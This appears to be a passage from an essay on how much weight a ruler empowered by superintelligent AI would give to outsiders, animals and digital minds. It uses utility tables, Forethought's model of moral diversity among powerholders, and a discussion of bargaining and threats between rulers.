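Habryka disagrees that indifference would lead to mass suffering. He argues that factory farming causes suffering only because meat currently comes from animals that can feel. The ideal cow for producing meat would be a mass of fat and muscle cells with no mind, and the ideal computer program for any purpose would likewise have no unneeded capacity for pain. If suffering did prove useful, a tiny amount of concern would be enough to make the ruler avoid it.

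Moret, by contrast, argues that natural selection produced suffering because it was useful for steering behavior, so an AI that designs large numbers of subprograms might find it useful for the same reason. Habryka answers that a mind built from scratch wouldn't inherit the mechanisms that evolution relied on. Both views are guesses, because nobody has evidence about minds of this kind.

The argument about the ideal cow is strongest for farm animals. If meat without animals became cheaper and tasted the same, even a ruler like Ben, who gives hens no weight, would have no use for cages. But the argument fails when someone wants the animal itself. A ruler who loved wilderness might spread it to other planets, including its starvation, parasites and predators. One who loved history might run simulations of the past so detailed that the people in them could suffer. Either ruler might reject a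 more efficient substitute that had no feelings. Moret lists both spreading wilderness and running such simulations among the ways that a civilization could create vast suffering without wishing anyone harm.

### How far a little concern goes

The optimists' best argument may be that generosity would cost a ruler little, since with superintelligent AI he could be millions or billions of times richer than anyone today. How much this helps depends on how his concern for himself and for others changes as he gets richer.

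Suppose a ruler has *R* = 10⁹ units of resources, each enough to support one person comfortably. He keeps *x* and gives *y* to outsiders, so *x* + *y* = *R*. The number *w* is the weight he gives outsiders, and ln is the natural logarithm, which grows by the same amount each time its argument doubles. The table shows what he does under different assumptions:

| What the ruler maximizes | Weight *w* | Keeps | Gives | Outsiders' share |
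|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln *x* + *wy* | 0.000001 | 1 million | 999 million | 99.9% |
| *x* + *wy* | Anything below 1 | 1 billion | 0 | 0% |
| ln *x* + *w* ln *y* | 0.01 | 990 million | 10 million | 1% |
| Any of these | 0 | 1 billion | 0 | 0% |

In the first row, each extra unit is worth less to the ruler the more he has, but a unit for outsiders always counts the same. Once he has *x* units, keeping another adds 1/*x* to his satisfaction, and giving it away adds 0.000001. He therefore gives nothing until he has a million units, then gives away everything beyond that. This is the most encouraging result in the table, because people who look indifferent today could become extremely generous if they were rich enough. But the threshold depends on the weight he gives outsiders, and if that weight were one billionth instead of one millionth, he would keep the whole billion.

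In the second row, the ruler always wants more for himself. Each unit he keeps adds 1 and each unit he gives adds only *w*, so he gives nothing, even if *w* is 0.99. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, he might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, want as many happy copies of himself as possible, collect galaxies, build shrines to himself or try to own more than a rival does. A loyal nationalist would behave the same way if *x* stood for his country's glory.

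In the third row, the ruler cares about outsiders but feels he has done most of what he should after helping some of them. His best split gives them a share of *w* / (1 + *w*), which is about 1% however wealthy he is. Even 1% of a vast fortune could be plenty for everyone alive. If he had a trillion units, outsiders would get 10 billion, more than one for each of the world's 8 billion people. But he would spend the other 99% on whatever else he liked, and that choice would determine whether most future beings lived well.

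With a weight of zero, extra wealth doesn't help. If he had a trillion times as much, outsiders would still get nothing.

A little malice works the same way as a little kindness. If *y* in the first row were spending on harm, a ruler who put a weight of one millionth on making other people suffer would spend 99.9% of his resources on it. Habryka's optimism is therefore justified only if kindness keeps growing with the number of beings it can help and hatred is satisfied after a few victims. Hatred of particular people probably is, but a general love of cruelty might not be, and one commenter sees no reason why it should grow any differently from a love of art.

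### Which case the evidence suggests

The 42-nation experiment and the Global Universalism Survey suggest that most people give foreigners a weight clearly above zero. Dividing the money, rather than giving it all to one person, fits the logarithms in the third row. But both studies involved only one or two recipients at a time, so they don't show whether people care a million times as much about a million foreigners as about one.

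There are some signs that they don't. In Syropoulos and colleagues' work on future people, even the participants most concerned about the far future gave all future generations together only 8 of 100 points. They seem to have cared about future generations as a single item, which is the case described in the third row.

The behavior of very rich people also fits the third row better than the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, about 6% of that income. In the third row, a 6% share implies a weight of about 0.064. In the first row, anyone with twice the wealth at which giving starts would give away half. The total could still come from a few people who give away nearly everything while many give nothing, and plenty of philanthropy goes to the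 donor's own university or city. Some billionaires also plan to give their money away later.

A typical ruler would probably give foreigners a modest share of his resources. If he were rich enough, that share could let those already alive live very well, but he might not create more of them. Habryka notes that most people want children, and want their children to have children, which would eventually fill the universe with people. One commenter suggests that a selfish ruler might instead hoard resources to prolong his own life.

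People seem to give animals much less weight, at least when helping them requires giving something up. If meat substitutes were cheap, the tiny share in the third row might be enough to end factory farming. But helping wild animals would mean taking on a new project, and the studies of farming and diet hardly show whether anyone would want to.

Even a well-meaning ruler could give some artificial minds a weight of zero. He might, like the typical respondent in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, want to be about two-thirds sure that an AI had experiences before giving it any weight. He would then give no weight to the minds he was less sure about, and he would put them to work. If most future minds are digital, as Newberry estimates, he could leave out most beings while treating every human well.

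All of this assumes that the ruler resembles the ordinary people in the studies. The way he gained power could have selected for someone more callous, in which case the weights would all be lower.

### From one ruler to a million

A single ruler's values are one draw from a varied population. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* asks how the odds change when more people share power. In its simplest model there are three types of powerholder:

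- **Bodhisattvas** want to fill as much of the universe as possible with many kinds of flourishing beings. (In Buddhism, a bodhisattva is someone who works to free all beings from suffering.)
- **Rivals** also want the whole universe, but for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched space.
- **Easygoers** want a good life for people in our own galaxy and don't much care about the rest.

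After an auction of the universe, easygoers own the nearby galaxies, while bodhisattvas and rivals divide the distant ones, which make up nearly all of the universe. The future's score is the bodhisattvas' share of the distant galaxies, or zero if there are no bodhisattvas.

Let *p* be the fraction of people who are bodhisattvas, *q* the fraction who are rivals and *N* the number of powerholders. The chance that all *N* are easygoers is (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ. If at least one isn't, the bodhisattvas' expected share is *p* / (*p* + *q*). The expected score is therefore

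*p* / (*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ]

The table gives this for three pairs of rates:

| Powerholders | *p* and *q* both 1 in 10,000 | *p* 1 in 10,000, *q* 1 in 100 | *p* and *q* both 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.43 |

In the first column, going from one powerholder to 10,000 multiplies the expected score by more than 4,000, and going from 10,000 to a million adds little. Each extra person is another chance to include a bodhisattva, but once the group has several people of each type, adding more only makes the result more predictable. In the second column, where rivals are a hundred times as common as bodhisattvas, the score never gets above 0.01.

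Nobody knows the true rates. Forethought estimates *p* by multiplying three guesses: 0.1% to 50% of people are committed enough to doing good, 10% to 50% of those would reflect in the right way, and 1% to 100% of those start from the right intuitions. The product ranges from one in a million to one in four. If the rate were one in four for both types, one ruler would have an expected score of 0.25, and ten rulers would have almost 0.5.

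People could also live well under a ruler who scores near zero. A kind easygoer who made our galaxy a paradise for trillions of people would score zero, because the model counts only what happens in the distant galaxies. Habryka and Herd would probably call that future good. The model is better at showing how much a single ruler might leave undone than whether people would suffer under him.

### Rulers who think alike

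The formula treats each powerholder as a separate random draw from humanity, but people who seize power together rarely differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people would. They may work at the same company, serve the same president or have joined the same movement because they agreed with it.

If 10,000 powerholders belong to ten factions of equal size, and everyone in a faction has the same values, there are only ten independent draws, and the expected score in the first column falls from 0.43 to about 0.001. Forethought acknowledges this limitation and considers it most serious for small groups, such as the staff of one AI laboratory. It would apply less to a large group of people who had simply become rich.

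Sharing a nationality wouldn't by itself make rulers this similar, because universalism varies far more within countries than between them. Selection by ideology or ruthlessness is a bigger worry, because it can change how common each kind of ruler is. If the struggle for power made bodhisattvas ten times rarer and left rivals as common as before, the best possible score in the first column would fall from 0.5 to 0.09.

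Some concerns are common enough that even a small group would probably include someone who holds them. In one of the American samples described earlier, about 6% of people were vegetarian. If the same share of people would speak up for animals, a ruler chosen at random would have a 6% chance of being one of them. A random group of ten would have a 46% chance of including at least one, and a random group of 100 would almost certainly include one.

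Forethought also expects people to reflect better when they have equals who disagree with them. A lone ruler might be surrounded by people who depend on him and AI systems that agree with him, like the man in Yudkowsky's padded cell. Having tens or hundreds of powerholders instead of one would provide most of the benefit of disagreement, but only if they talked to each other.

Having more powerholders also raises the chance that one of them wants to destroy everything, or would risk doing so to get his way. If one person in 100,000 is like that, a group of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, while a group of a million almost certainly contains several. This matters only if one person can do irreversible damage before the others stop him, which Forethought considers fairly unlikely. Herd considers it likely if many people control AI systems that can invent new weapons, and so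 prefers to have very few people in control. Considering only moral diversity, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million. It adds that other considerations, such as fairness and the kind of people who carry out coups, probably favor spreading power more widely.

### What rulers could agree on

Several rulers can also do things together that none of them would do alone. Take the ruler in the second row of the weight table, who gives nothing to outsiders because he values a unit for them less than a unit for himself. Suppose his weight is 0.001. If he alone gives one unit, he loses 1 and gains 0.001. But if 2,000 rulers with the same weight agree to give one unit each, each loses 1 and gains 2,000 × 0.001 = 2, so they would all accept the deal. In general, a deal like this is possible once the number of rulers exceeds 1/*w*, where *w* is the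 weight, so in this example 1,000 rulers would break even.

Rulers could also make such agreements only within their ingroup. In an example adapted from Forethought, ten rulers from ten countries each value their country's glory at 80% as much as their own projects, and the happiness of all beings at 11%. If each spends one unit on everyone's happiness, the total is worth 10 × 0.11 = 1.1 to each ruler, more than the 1 they would get from spending their unit on their own projects, so they agree to do it. But if the ten come from five countries, two from each, each pair can agree to promote their country's glory instead. That is worth 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 to each ruler, so they prefer it to the agreement to help everyone.

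MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade between rulers who want different things. If most people want a comfortable human civilization in our galaxy, and a small minority wants as many happy beings as possible, the minority can have the other galaxies and both groups get nearly everything they want. Similarly, if most rulers care little about digital minds but would lose almost nothing by treating them well, the few who do care could offer the others something in return for doing so. Both trades require someone with power to hold the minority view, because a lone ruler would have no reason to bargain with people who had nothing he needed. This is why MacAskill and Moorhouse count concentrated power among the main obstacles to a great future.

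Trade works less well between people who want the same resources for different purposes. Two rulers who each want the universe to worship their own god have little to offer each other, even though they may seem more alike than a believer and an environmentalist. Some outcomes can satisfy people with different values, such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. But if each side wants as much as possible of something very specific, a compromise may be little better than dividing the resources. A majority could also vote to ban something that a minority values highly, even if the majority cares little about it.

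Bargaining allows people to threaten each other, a danger that rule by one person would mostly avoid. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of animals unless Bob hands over his resources. If he gives in, he has less left to do good with. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer because he cared about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied threats closely, but they warn that if suffering counts for much more than happiness, even a small fraction of resources spent on carrying out threats could cancel most of the good in the future.
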